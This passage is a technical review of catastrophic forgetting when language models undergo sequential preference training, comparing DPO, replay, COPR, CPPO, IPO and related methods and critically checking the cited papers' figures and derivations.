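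On HelpSteer2, the verbosity margin fell by 0.273 (6.7 percent) and the coherence margin by 0.205 (22.2 percent). The absolute losses were similar, but the percentage loss was much smaller for verbosity because its margin started more than four times as large.

Harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF lost nothing during helpfulness training, and Bhandari and colleagues put this down to the strength of the safety signal. Many of the harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a plainly unsafe answer, which makes them easy to learn. There is a simpler explanation, though. When they trained the original model on the helpfulness pairs alone, harmlessness accuracy rose from 50 to 73.5 percent, probably because most of the preferred answers in those pairs were benign. The second stage was pushing in the same direction as the first, so the run doesn't show whether a strong safety preference would survive training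 that pushes against it. (Helpfulness in the opposite order is the case in which margin and accuracy disagree.)

On UltraFeedback, performance on both earlier objectives improved. The two objectives overlap heavily, and training on instruction following alone had already brought honesty accuracy to 84.3 percent. The second stage added only 1.7 points to that accuracy but more than doubled the honesty margin. Much of the apparent gain therefore comes from the model widening the margin on pairs it had already moved in the right direction, which is expected when a second, similar stage starts with a fresh reference model.

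In every run, the margin rose for some preference pairs and fell for others. By the length-normalised measure, 39.3 percent of the helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF gained during harmlessness training, although that run had the largest relative loss. About a fifth of the pairs in the UltraFeedback runs failed to gain. The most confident preferences, those with the highest earlier margins, did not always lose the most. In HH-RLHF, the quarter of helpfulness pairs with the highest earlier margins lost the most, but when the training order was reversed, harmlessness losses were largest in the two lowest quarters, at about 0.025 in each, compared with 0.009 in the highest. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the gain in harmlessness rose steadily with earlier confidence, from 0.032 in the lowest quarter to 0.151 in the highest. For honesty in UltraFeedback, the gain rose from 0.019 to 1.027.

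Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how the two objectives relate, on signal strength and on training order. The amount of training also differed across the four datasets, which makes these factors harder to separate. Each HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF stage took about 281 optimiser steps, while the HelpSteer2 stages took 58 or 69 and the UltraFeedback stages 875, with smaller batches.

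### Do the gradients pull against each other?

A common explanation for forgetting is that the new domain's gradient points against the old one's. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ down the new domain's gradient, the loss on the old domain changes by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\mathrm{new}}$$

so a negative dot product means that the step makes the old loss worse. Bhandari and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients five to eight times in each run. At these points they computed the old domain's gradient on a fixed batch, took its cosine with the gradient of the current training step, and then let training continue undisturbed. A cosine of −1 would mean complete opposition and +1 complete agreement. The average cosines for the eight runs lay between −0.007 and +0.028, which corresponds to angles between 90.4 and 88.4 degrees. They read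 this as little evidence that direct opposition was the main cause.

The measurement is weak evidence. Each gradient has 83,886,080 components, and two random vectors of that size have a cosine of zero, give or take about 0.0001, so near-orthogonality is normal. Real gradients have far more structure than random vectors, so 0.0001 can't serve as the threshold for a meaningful cosine. A cosine of −0.007 might still matter a good deal over 281 steps. A useful comparison would be the cosine between two batches from the same domain. If that were also close to zero, say 0.02, we could conclude almost nothing from a near-zero cosine between domains.

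In UltraFeedback, training on instruction following raised the honesty margin by 7.783, the largest improvement in any earlier objective, yet the average cosine in that run was −0.001. If the cosine can't detect an improvement this large, its failure to detect opposition in HH-RLHF doesn't rule it out.

Bhandari and colleagues also concatenated all the entries of the $A$ and $B$ matrices into one vector and compared the stage-1 vector with the change made in stage 2. The change was 4.5 to 16.1 percent as long as the stage-1 vector and almost exactly perpendicular to it. This too looks like evidence that stage 2 preserved what the model learned in stage 1.

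But the stage-1 vector contains the random starting values of $A$ as well as what the model learned. The PEFT library, which they used, by default draws each entry of $A$ uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{in}}}$ and $1/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{in}}}$. For rank 32 and seven matrices in each of 32 layers, these starting values alone have an expected length of

$$\sqrt{32\times 7\times \tfrac{32}{3}} \approx 48.9$$

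The stage-1 vectors have reported lengths between 48.77 and 49.44 in all eight runs. If the runs used the default initialization, nearly all of that length comes from the random starting values, so it is unsurprising that the second stage moved at right angles to it. Subtracting the starting values, or comparing the products $BA$, would give a meaningful angle.

Bhandari and colleagues call this evidence suggestive rather than causal. They note that the gradients cover only the adapter parameters and one fixed batch, and that doubling $B$ while halving $A$ changes the raw adapter vector but not the model. The other limits they list are a single model family, training with adapters only, four dataset pairs and one set of training settings. They think more likely explanations are drift in the data distribution, a stronger signal from one objective than the other, indirect movement inside the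 network, and the absence of old data during the second stage.

### Adding up the effects of the two domains

Bhandari and colleagues' results also allow a direct test of the ideal formula. If rewards add, training on the second domain should change an old margin by the same amount whether it starts from the first-stage model or the original model. They trained in both orders and scored every model on both domains, so both changes are available for every run.

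| Dataset | Order of training | Change in the first domain's margin during stage 2 | Change when the same data trained the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmlessness, helpfulness | −0.218 | −0.362 |
| HH-RLHF | helpfulness, harmlessness | −0.503 | −0.508 |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity, coherence | −0.273 | −0.363 |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence, verbosity | −0.205 | −0.005 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmlessness, helpfulness | +2.859 | +1.318 |
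| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpfulness, harmlessness | +0.608 | +0.761 |
| UltraFeedback | instruction following, honesty | +6.919 | +6.152 |
| UltraFeedback | honesty, instruction following | +7.783 | +7.471 |

The direction of the change is the same in all eight runs, and its size is similar in most. The largest discrepancy is in coherence, which fell by 0.205 even though verbosity training had barely affected it in the original model.

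In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by about 0.5 whether or not the model had first trained on helpfulness. So the second stage seems to have taught the model a new preference that conflicted with the labels on the helpfulness prompts, rather than erasing what the model had learned in the first stage. The conflict probably arose because the harmless answers in this dataset often refuse or deflect, which is a poor way to answer an ordinary question.

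It also explains why the two orders ended with nearly the same margins in HH-RLHF. The final harmlessness margins were 0.707 and 0.609, and the final helpfulness margins were 0.283 and 0.228. The losses of 23.6 percent in one order and 68.8 percent in the other mostly reflect how much each dataset damages the other domain and how large the margin was beforehand. The first stage also did not make the model worse at learning. Helpfulness training added 0.791 to the helpfulness margin after harmlessness training and 0.731 without it.

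I would not take the agreement as proof that these models reached the ideal policy.

Two small updates to any network have roughly additive effects on its log-probabilities, so the sums would also be about right in a model far from the optimum. The numbers are averages from a single seed, and accuracy doesn't add up in this way. Still, a developer may be able to forecast the effect of the second stage by first training a copy of the original model on the new domain and scoring it on the old test pairs. If the margin on those pairs falls, it will probably fall in the real sequence too.

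### When one preference almost disappears

Experiments on agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, show a larger loss. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools that scores safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. For example, one asks the agent to raise a patient's metformin dose without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B made up a dose and entered it in the record before safety training, but asked the user for the dose afterwards.

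Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO and adapters, in both domain orders, with two values of beta and three seeds. The preference pairs came from 27 models' attempts at the tasks, and each stage used the previous model as its reference. Plaut used half the tasks for training and half for testing. One model scored the training data and another scored the test runs, so that the trained models couldn't do well merely by learning one judge's habits.

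The retention measure compares a model trained only on safety (S), one trained only on helpfulness (H), and one trained on safety and then helpfulness (S,H).

$$\mathrm{Persist}(S) = \frac{\mathrm{Safety}(S,H)-\mathrm{Safety}(H)}{\mathrm{Safety}(S)-\mathrm{Safety}(H)}$$

A value of 1 means that helpfulness training took away no safety, and 0 means that the model ended up no safer than if it had never had safety training. The average was 0.84 at both values of beta, so the model kept most of its earlier safety. When safety training came second, the model lost nearly all of its earlier helpfulness gains. The corresponding figure was 0.11 at a beta of 0.05 and 0.04 at a beta of 0.1, and both confidence intervals include zero.

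Plaut argues that the reference model can't explain this, because the safety stage was tied to its own reference in the same way and still moved the model much further than the helpfulness stage did, and because both training orders followed the same rule.

Additive rewards might explain the asymmetry. Both orders ended close to the model trained only on safety, as would be expected from adding a large safety term to a small helpfulness term. Across all training configurations, safety and helpfulness also traded off roughly along a straight line ($R^2 = 0.77$). If both orders led to the same point on such a line, the two persistence values would add up to 1. The observed sums are 0.95 and 0.88. On this reading, the persistence of safety and the disappearance of helpfulness are largely the same result.

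This explanation remains a conjecture, because Plaut did not test it and scores from 0 to 3 are not log-probabilities. Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Training on the average of both scores at once produced only another point on the line, even though the data included attempts that were both safe and helpful. The order of the stages is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem, though this combined training used fewer pairs.

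*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports weak final safety after three stages of DPO, on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness. With helpfulness and truthfulness data from UltraFeedback, a Llama-3 model's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests in the AdvBench test set rose from 46.73 percent before the three stages to 52.69 percent after them. A Mistral model's rate rose from 20.19 to 27.11 percent. The paper's own method, which restricts where later updates can go, reached 87.30 percent with Llama-3 and 78.00 percent with Mistral on the same sequence.

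Final scores like these don't show how much harmlessness the model learned in the first stage, so we can't calculate the loss from them. A large loss is plausible, because in a two-stage comparison plain DPO ended at 71.24 percent and DPO with the restriction ended at 93.84 percent. If both runs had the same harmlessness stage, the model probably learned much more harmlessness in that stage than the plain run retained.

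Lin and colleagues attribute the erosion of earlier alignment to gradients that are not orthogonal, while Bhandari and colleagues found nearly orthogonal gradients. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because even a small cosine between gradients can have a large cumulative effect. The tests also differ, since Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed pairs of answers, whereas the AdvBench figures are ratings of text the model generated.

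Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on coding problems in three successive DPO stages, but their results don't justify the alarming title of their paper, *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*. In four of five chains, the best score in the third stage was lower than in the first. But each stage used different problems, of differing difficulty, and they did not retest the model on the earlier ones, so the experiment did not measure forgetting. When they repeated it with up to three seeds, the average changes ranged from −0.125 to +0.167, and they could not statistically distinguish any two of the five ways of choosing training settings.

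### DPO and supervised fine-tuning

The strongest claims that preference training causes catastrophic forgetting often rest on training sequences that also include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. Li and colleagues state that traditional alignment methods cause catastrophic forgetting, and their six-stage run without protection against forgetting did show large losses, with backward transfer of −9.21 points by the model judge and −19.06 by BLEU-4. But every stage ran supervised fine-tuning before DPO, so the losses can't be attributed to DPO alone.

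Supervised fine-tuning can undo much of a model's earlier safety training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave three models safety training with DPO and then fine-tuned them on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers. The share of AdvBench responses that a judge model rated harmful rose from 0.06 to 75.40 percent for Mistral-7B and from 7.56 to 48.53 percent for Vicuna-7B. None of the plain DPO sequences above has a measured loss of safety on this scale.

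Chen and colleagues came to a similar view while building their legal and journalistic model. They found that naive supervised fine-tuning quickly degraded general abilities, even with older data mixed in, and that DPO was much more robust. They dropped the separate supervised stage and ran two DPO stages instead, first a broad one and then one for long research tasks. However, they were concerned with general ability rather than earlier preferences.

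Zhang and colleagues propose that the answers used for safety training also contribute to forgetting. Safety-trained models often refuse in fixed wording. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". They suspect that a model learns such wording as an isolated habit, with little connection to the content of the request, so later training easily overwrites it. In a test on Llama-3-8B, a fixed refusal produced a gradient norm of 58.56 and an unrelated fixed sentence produced 54.37, while answers written for each request produced only 7.34. The answers written for each request were already close to what the model might say, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't separate this from the effects of the answers' length and content.

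Their evidence is better for supervised safety training than for DPO. When supervised training taught Llama-3-8B fixed refusals, later fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses from 41.86 to 79.83 percent. When it taught answers that explained the harm, the share rose clearly less, from 35.07 to 60.61 percent. In the DPO experiments, more natural preferred answers lowered the final share by only 2 to 4 points. Two of the three models ended up safer with these answers mainly because they had started out safer. Later fine-tuning increased their share of harmful responses more with the natural answers than without them, by 42.3 points against 41.0 for Vicuna and 26.3 against 20.5 for Alpaca-7B.

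## Replaying old preferences and constraining the new policy

The simplest way to keep old preferences is joint training, which trains the original model on all the old and new data shuffled together. Every domain then contributes to the loss throughout training. A single run over ten equally large domains takes about as much computation as ten separate stages, but a developer who starts again each time a domain arrives trains on 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 domains' worth of data instead of 10. With RLHF, the developer also has to retrain the reward model each time.

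Joint training is impossible without the old data. A company may have had to delete its users' comparisons for privacy reasons, and a developer who adapts someone else's open model usually never had the data. *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) assumes the second situation in its experiments and gives the open chatbot Vicuna as an example.

Even with all the data, a developer has to settle conflicts between domains. Suppose the same two answers have opposite labels in two domains, and a share $q$ of the labels favours answer A. The DPO loss on this pair is lowest at a margin of $\log(q/(1-q))$ in favour of A, which is zero for an even split and about 1.1 when labels favour A three to one. Unless the developer weights the domains, the loss favours the answer preferred in the larger one.

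Every remedy should still be compared with joint training, because measures of forgetting miss some of the performance lost by training on domains in sequence. In *COPR*'s experiments, supervised fine-tuning on three domains in sequence ended with scores of 0.772 for dialogue, 0.771 for summaries and 0.580 for film reviews, while joint fine-tuning on the same data reached 0.825, 0.781 and 0.641. The gap is largest for film reviews, which backward transfer leaves out because they came last and no later stage could have made the model forget them.

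Joint training isn't a strict upper limit, though. Zhang and colleagues retrained a summarisation model on all their data with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF). It scored 2.666, well below the 3.207 of their own sequential method. They attribute the gap to PPO's instability. The jointly trained model also scored 0.061 lower on the first topic than a model trained on that topic alone. Sharing one model between domains can therefore reduce performance even when the domains are trained together, and a fair comparison of joint and sequential training needs the same algorithm for both.

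### Storing and mixing old pairs

Replay is a cheap approximation to joint training. The developer stores a sample of each old domain, the memory, and adds its loss to that of the new domain with some weight $w$:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{new}} + w\,L_{\mathrm{memory}}$$

With ten domains of equal size and 5 percent of each kept in memory, the whole sequence takes 12.25 domains' worth of training, compared with 10 without replay and 55 if the model is retrained on all the domains so far each time a new one arrives.

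*COPR* provides the best evidence on how much to store, having tested four memory sizes on the TIL-HF benchmark. At the default size of 5 percent, in the last stage, the model trained on 24,900 film reviews, about 1,760 stored dialogue examples and 740 stored summaries.

| Share of old data stored | Mean score after the last stage | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.764 | −0.041 |
| 2% | 0.778 | −0.022 |
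| 5% | 0.774 | −0.029 |
| 10% | 0.784 | −0.019 |

Increasing the memory from 1 to 2 percent halved the forgetting, and increasing it to 10 percent helped little more. But 2 percent also did better than 5 percent, and each setting had only three seeds, so some of these differences are probably noise. The runs also used the constraint that COPR adds to replay, so DPO with plain replay may need more examples.

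Replay doesn't always help. *φ-DPO* reports results for seven ways of fine-tuning multimodal models, each with and without replay. On a sequence of five subject areas, such as medicine and finance, replay reduced forgetting for six of the seven. For example, it improved the backward transfer of plain LoRA fine-tuning from −14.97 points to −7.15. On a sequence of four abilities, such as reading text in images and operating a graphical interface, six of the seven forgot more with replay, though two of them only slightly. These are supervised tasks scored by accuracy, so the figures may not carry over to preferences. In Li and colleagues' six-stage preference sequence, replay reduced the loss from 9.21 to 6.66 points, as scored by the model judge.

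Random sampling is the obvious way to choose which old examples to store, because the average loss on a random sample estimates the loss on the whole domain. COPR stores the same share of every domain, which leaves very few examples from a small domain, so a minimum number per domain seems sensible. There is little reason to store only the pairs that the model orders most confidently, because in Bhandari and colleagues' HH-RLHF runs those pairs lost the most in only one of the two training orders.

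Mixing can be as simple as shuffling the stored examples into the new data, as an early version of *COPR* did. In the film review stage, stored examples would then make up about 9 percent of the training data. For old domains to fill half of every batch, a developer has to repeat each stored example about ten times for every pass through the new data, and this repetition makes the examples easier for the model to memorise.

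Replaying stored pairs with DPO also requires a reference model. With the previous model as the reference, training teaches the old preference a second time instead of only preserving it. With the original model, a stored pair with Bhandari and colleagues' average harmlessness margin of 0.925 starts with a gradient weight of 0.28 instead of 0.5, and the weight rises only if the margin shrinks. The original model therefore seems better suited to retention, and using it requires storing only two log-probabilities per pair. The COPR experiments do not compare the two choices.

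### Does DPO overfit the stored pairs?

Whichever reference the developer uses, the DPO loss on a stored pair keeps falling as the margin grows. *COPR* objects to DPO with replay mainly because the model trains on the same few pairs at every stage, widening their margins until it overfits them. The revised version of *COPR* (Findings of ACL 2025) tracked the stored examples through three stages and found that DPO clearly widened the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers.

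DPO does this to any pair it trains on, so this alone doesn't show overfitting. If the model were overfitting, the gap between its margins on stored pairs and on held-out pairs from the same domain would grow. The direct measures of forgetting are also inconclusive. DPO with replay had a backward transfer of −0.024, slightly better than COPR's −0.029 in the 2024 version and slightly worse than its −0.019 in the revised one.

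The revised version also reports that DPO made the generated text less varied. The share of distinct word pairs was 0.419 for DPO with replay, 0.661 for COPR and 0.686 for human text. *COPR* presents this as evidence of preference collapse, in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. But a model can repeat phrases without ignoring minority preferences. The comparison also does not include DPO without replay, so replay may not be the cause.

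If runaway margins are the problem, a finite target should help. IPO (identity preference optimisation), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets one for each pair. Write $h$ for the amount by which the log-probability gap has grown relative to the reference, so that the reward margin is $\beta h$. IPO minimises

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At a beta of 0.1, the gap should grow by 5. If it grows further, the gradient changes sign and shrinks the gap again. For a single pair, COPR's target growth in the 2024 version is $1/\beta$, twice as much. Halving beta in IPO would give the same target.

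On TIL-HF, however, IPO with replay did worse than DPO with replay in all three domains and had slightly worse backward transfer (−0.028 against −0.024). This would count against COPR's explanation, since IPO has the finite target that DPO lacks, but it is unclear which loss produced the IPO scores. The appendix of the revised version confuses the two methods. It attributes the identity mapping, IPO's central idea, to DPO and describes IPO as a procedure that works through a ranked list of answers.

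### How COPR sets its targets and holds them

COPR starts from a prompt with $J$ answers, ranked from the worst ($j=1$) to the best ($j=J$), and gives each an advantage, meaning a reward relative to the average for that prompt. In the 2024 version of *COPR* the advantages are evenly spaced:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_j = \frac{2j-J-1}{J}$$

Four answers get scores of −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, from worst to best, and two answers get −0.5 and 0.5. The even spacing imitates the scores of a reward model after one small training step. The reward model starts with equal scores for all answers, so each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. An answer's new score therefore depends only on how many others it beat and how many beat it.

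The next step puts these advantages into the formula for the best policy. The sum $Z(x)$ over all possible texts is still impossible to compute, but it cancels if COPR looks only at relative probabilities within the ranked list $Y$:

$$P_t^*(y_j\mid Y) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_j\mid x)\,\exp(\mathrm{Adv}_j/\beta)}{\sum_{k=1}^{J}\pi_{t-1}(y_k\mid x)\,\exp(\mathrm{Adv}_k/\beta)}$$

If the previous model gives two answers equal probability and beta is 1, the factors are $e^{-0.5}=0.61$ and $e^{0.5}=1.65$, so the target gives about 27 percent to the rejected answer and 73 percent to the chosen one. COPR would pull a model that had reached 90 percent on the chosen answer back to 73. DPO has no finite target for this pair, and its loss is still falling when the chosen answer reaches 99.9 percent.

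Beta determines how moderate the target is. At a beta of 0.1, the same two answers have target odds of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. The target also depends on the previous model's probabilities. If that model gave the rejected answer ten times the probability of the chosen one, the target at a beta of 1 gives the chosen answer a probability of only 21 percent.

Training then reduces the KL divergence between the model's own relative probabilities, $P_\theta$, and the target. Relative probabilities don't depend on the listed answers' total probability, so the model could match the target while making every listed answer less likely. COPR therefore adds a supervised loss on the best answer. Removing this loss changed the mean final score by only 0.001 in the 2024 version.

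To preserve an old domain $i$, COPR keeps its memory $M_i$ together with the target probabilities from that stage. These are a few numbers per prompt, and the developer doesn't need to keep the old model. The constraint is

$$C_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{x\in M_i}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta \,\|\, P_i^*\big) - d_i \;\le\; 0$$

where $d_i$ is the same average divergence at the start of the new stage. The model may change in any way that leaves it, on average, no further from the old targets than it was when the stage began. COPR recomputes the threshold for each stage, however. A stage that ends with the constraint broken hands a looser threshold to the next one, so small losses can add up over a long sequence.

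Each constraint has a multiplier $\lambda_i$, which the training loop updates along with the model:

$$\ln\lambda_i \leftarrow \ln\lambda_i + \rho\,\lambda_i\,C_i(\theta), \qquad L = \frac{L_{\mathrm{new}}+\sum_i\lambda_iC_i(\theta)}{1+\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

Here $\rho$ is a step size. The multiplier grows while the model violates a constraint ($C_i > 0$) and shrinks once the model is back within the threshold. With one old domain, a multiplier of 1 weights the old and new objectives equally, and a multiplier of 3 gives the old objective three quarters of the weight. If the multiplier were fixed, the constraint would amount to ordinary replay of COPR's own loss, because a constant threshold has no gradient.

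The revised version replaces the KL divergence with the squared difference of log-probabilities. The divergence weights each answer by the model's probability, so an answer that people like has little effect if the model gives it a low probability. The revised version also draws the size of the advantages at random. For two answers and a beta of 1, the average target gap falls from 1 to two thirds.

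### COPR's results on TIL-HF

Both versions report final scores for Llama-7B, a model from early 2023, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The replay methods stored 5 percent of the old data, and the averages below are simple means of the three domain scores.

| Method | Dialogue | Summaries | Film reviews | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint RLHF | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 |
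| COPR, revised version | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 |
| COPR, 2024 version | 0.860 | 0.783 | 0.679 | 0.774 |
| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 |
| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.742 |
| IPO with replay | 0.814 | 0.741 | 0.654 | 0.736 |
| Supervised fine-tuning in sequence | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.580 | 0.708 |

COPR came close to joint RLHF, but the joint scores varied so much between runs (by 0.055 for dialogue) that comparing against them can't show whether COPR did better than DPO with replay. There are also no joint runs of DPO or COPR, so we can't tell how much training in sequence lowered each method's scores.

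An ablation gives better evidence of what protects the old domains. In the 2024 version, COPR without any old data had a mean final score of 0.700. Replaying stored examples with COPR's own loss raised it to 0.755, and the full constraint raised it to 0.774. In the revised version of *COPR*, the three scores were 0.712, 0.752 and 0.778. Using old data therefore accounted for 60 to 75 percent of the improvement, and the way COPR used it accounted for the rest. Fixing the multiplier at 1 lowered the score by 0.013 in the 2024 version and by 0.019 in the revised one.

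The order of the domains mattered about as much as the choice of method. Across the four orders tested with the 2024 version, the mean final score ranged from 0.762 to 0.784. The worst order, with summaries first and film reviews last, had a backward transfer of −0.049. The 0.022 range is larger than COPR's 0.016 lead over DPO with replay in the default order. DPO was not run in the other three orders, so although COPR may well be the better method, the evidence for this comes from a single order and is weak.

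### CPPO: choosing which samples to learn from and which to keep

CPPO, an earlier method with the same first author, stores no old preferences. It changes the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. The model writes answers to new prompts, a reward model scores them, and CPPO decides for each answer how strongly to learn from it and how strongly to preserve the probability that the old model gave it. Leaving out the usual term for predicting rewards, the objective is

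$$\mathbb{E}\Big[u(x,y)\,L_{\mathrm{PPO}}(x,y) - v(x,y)\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $L_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is the ordinary PPO objective, $u$ is the learning weight and $v$ the retention weight. The squared term uses only the tokens the model actually wrote. A KL penalty over the whole vocabulary would be more thorough, but for 512 summaries of 50 tokens it would have to store about 1.3 billion numbers instead of 25,600.

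The weights depend on whether an answer's probability and reward are unusually high or low within the batch.

| Probability | Reward | Learning weight | Retention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Raised | Raised |
| High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |

When an answer has a high probability but a low reward, CPPO trains against it and stops protecting its old probability. It also drops this protection for a rare answer with a high reward, so that the answer can become more common. If both values are low, CPPO treats the answer as noise. Ordinary answers keep weights of about 1. Zhang and colleagues set the weights either with a fixed formula or by a short optimisation for each batch, and the two versions gave similar results.

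CPPO has two weak points when the domains differ in more than topic. In the underlying theory, the retention term applies to prompts from the previous domain, but the experiments assume that those prompts are no longer available, so the term covers only answers to new prompts. The reward model can also forget. After training on the second set of topics, its accuracy on comparisons from the first fell from 74.4 to 69.7 percent. With a penalty on changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier outputs, it fell only to 72.0 percent.

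In the main experiment, a small GPT-2 model learned to summarise relationship posts and then posts on other topics. During the second stage, the score on relationship posts rose by 0.161 with CPPO and fell by 0.080 with PPO. CPPO's final score on all topics was 3.207, against 2.612 for PPO. But CPPO already had most of this lead after the first stage (3.180 against 2.629), when there were no earlier preferences to preserve. Its advantage came mainly from more stable training, which gave it a better starting point for the second stage.

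The scores call for some caution because the scoring model gave human-written summaries 2.958, less than it gave summaries from a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Human raters placed CPPO above PPO but below the human-written summaries. They rated summaries of 100 posts, and a larger GPT-2 model averaged 4.73 with CPPO and 4.37 with PPO, while the human-written summaries averaged 4.90.

In later tests in the revised *COPR*, which used questions from 18 Reddit communities split into three groups, CPPO had the best mean score, 0.890, against 0.879 for joint RLHF and 0.877 for COPR. On TIL-HF, where the task changes between stages, CPPO scored lower than DPO with replay, which the paper attributes to the reward model. CPPO therefore looks better suited to new topics than to new criteria.

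For image tasks, *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a reward bonus for outputs that drift little from earlier behaviour. After each change of task, this bonus stayed higher than in a model trained without it. This is expected because the bonus is part of what training maximises, so accuracy on old tasks is a better test of retention.

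### Adding earlier rewards to the DPO loss

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, brought a constraint on earlier preferences into DPO itself, without a memory or a reward model. They begin with a constrained problem, which is to maximise the new reward while the average of each earlier reward stays above a threshold and the policy stays close to the previous one. For two stages, the solution is

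$$\pi_2^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{a\,R_1(x,y)+R_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $a$ sets the importance of the first reward. The stage-1 model already contains $R_1$ once, so the total is $(1+a)R_1+R_2$, whereas ordinary sequential DPO gives $R_1+R_2$. In the earlier example with answers A and B, ordinary sequential DPO ended at odds of 2.7 to 1 for A, and with $a=0.5$ the odds become 7.4 to 1.

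The first reward is available without a reward model, because DPO can read it from the change between the original model and the stage-1 model. Let $h_1$ be the growth of a pair's log-probability gap in stage 1 and $h_2$ its growth in stage 2. The loss for the second stage is then

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h_2 - a\beta h_1)\big]$$

The pairs and labels all come from the second domain. A pair gets more weight when stage 1 had already moved the model towards the chosen answer, making $h_1$ positive, and less when the two domains' criteria disagree, making $h_1$ negative. With a beta of 0.1, $a=0.5$ and a stage-1 shift of 10 towards or away from the chosen answer, the starting weight is 0.62 or 0.38 respectively, compared with 0.5 for both in ordinary DPO.

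The constraint is soft because Lou and colleagues fix $a$ in advance, so it does not increase when an earlier reward drops below its threshold, as COPR's multiplier would. Like DPO's loss, theirs has no finite minimum, and with enough steps the model can still overturn an earlier preference on a conflicting pair. The term also covers only prompts from the new domain. This matters little in their main experiment, because PKU-SafeRLHF has both labels for the same pairs. If the new domain had different prompts, the method would protect preferences on the old prompts only indirectly, and the developer would have to run the earlier models on the new data.

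If $a$ is the same for all earlier stages, the ideal policy after three stages weights the rewards by $1+2a$, $1+a$ and 1, from the oldest domain to the newest. At $a=0.5$, the oldest domain counts twice as much as the newest. A developer who wants equal weights would therefore keep $a$ at zero, which is ordinary sequential DPO, or reduce it as the sequence grows.

Lou and colleagues compared their method with sequential DPO on Llama 2 models by measuring the share of questions their model answered better.

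| Test set | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| AlpacaEval, helpfulness | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 41.9% | 57.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 40.5% | 54.3% |

The larger model improved in both helpfulness and harmlessness. The smaller one became much more helpful but less harmless than with sequential DPO, so the added term did not remove the trade-off between the two for that model.

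Their method also beat DPO trained on a single mixed set of labels in every test, but this is weak evidence that sequential training is better than joint training. The mixing rule prioritized harmlessness and assigned a random label whenever both answers were harmless, which discarded the helpfulness labels where they could have been used safely. A joint run that kept those labels would be a much stronger baseline.

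### Using DPO to retain tasks

*φ-DPO* uses preference pairs to keep a multimodal model from forgetting tasks. The preferred answers are the new task's reference answers, and the rejected ones are plausible wrong answers generated by a language model and checked by people. Training combines supervised learning with a DPO loss that uses the previous model as its reference. Each pair's DPO loss is multiplied by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct preference. With $\gamma=2$, a pair with $p=0.9$ keeps a hundredth of its loss. This factor is meant to stop common kinds of example from dominating training. It would also slow the growth of margins on replayed pairs, but it doesn't give those margins a finite target.

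On the five subject areas, backward transfer was −2.71 points with distillation, which penalises divergence from the previous model's outputs. It was −1.33 with ordinary DPO and −0.37 with the extra factor. Average accuracy after the last task was 69.21 with distillation, 71.74 with ordinary DPO and 74.00 with the extra factor. These are good results for a method without replay, but the experiments measured correct answers to new tasks and did not test whether an earlier preference survived.

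The theory in the paper doesn't explain them. It gives a lower bound on the KL divergence from the previous model,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{t-1}\,\|\,\pi_t)\;\ge\;\frac{(\log 2-L_{\mathrm{DPO}})^2}{C}$$

and concludes that a small DPO loss keeps the new model close to the old one. The bound implies the opposite. At the start of a stage the two models are identical and the loss is $\log 2$, so the bound is zero. As the loss falls towards zero, the bound rises, which means that the model has to move away. The paper also gives an upper bound proportional to the loss, but with fixed constants the two bounds contradict each other once the loss is small enough.

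The experiments with beta are more useful. At a beta of 0.01, accuracy measured right after each task averaged 75.43 percent, and backward transfer was −2.66 points. At 0.1, accuracy was 74.29 percent and backward transfer was −0.37 points. Raising beta to 0.5 improved backward transfer by only another 0.05 points and lowered accuracy to 72.11 percent.

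## Training on the model's own current answers

Replay and constraints protect old preferences with stored pairs or copies of earlier models. A developer can also have the model write the new answers itself during training. In ordinary DPO, people or other models write them before training begins.

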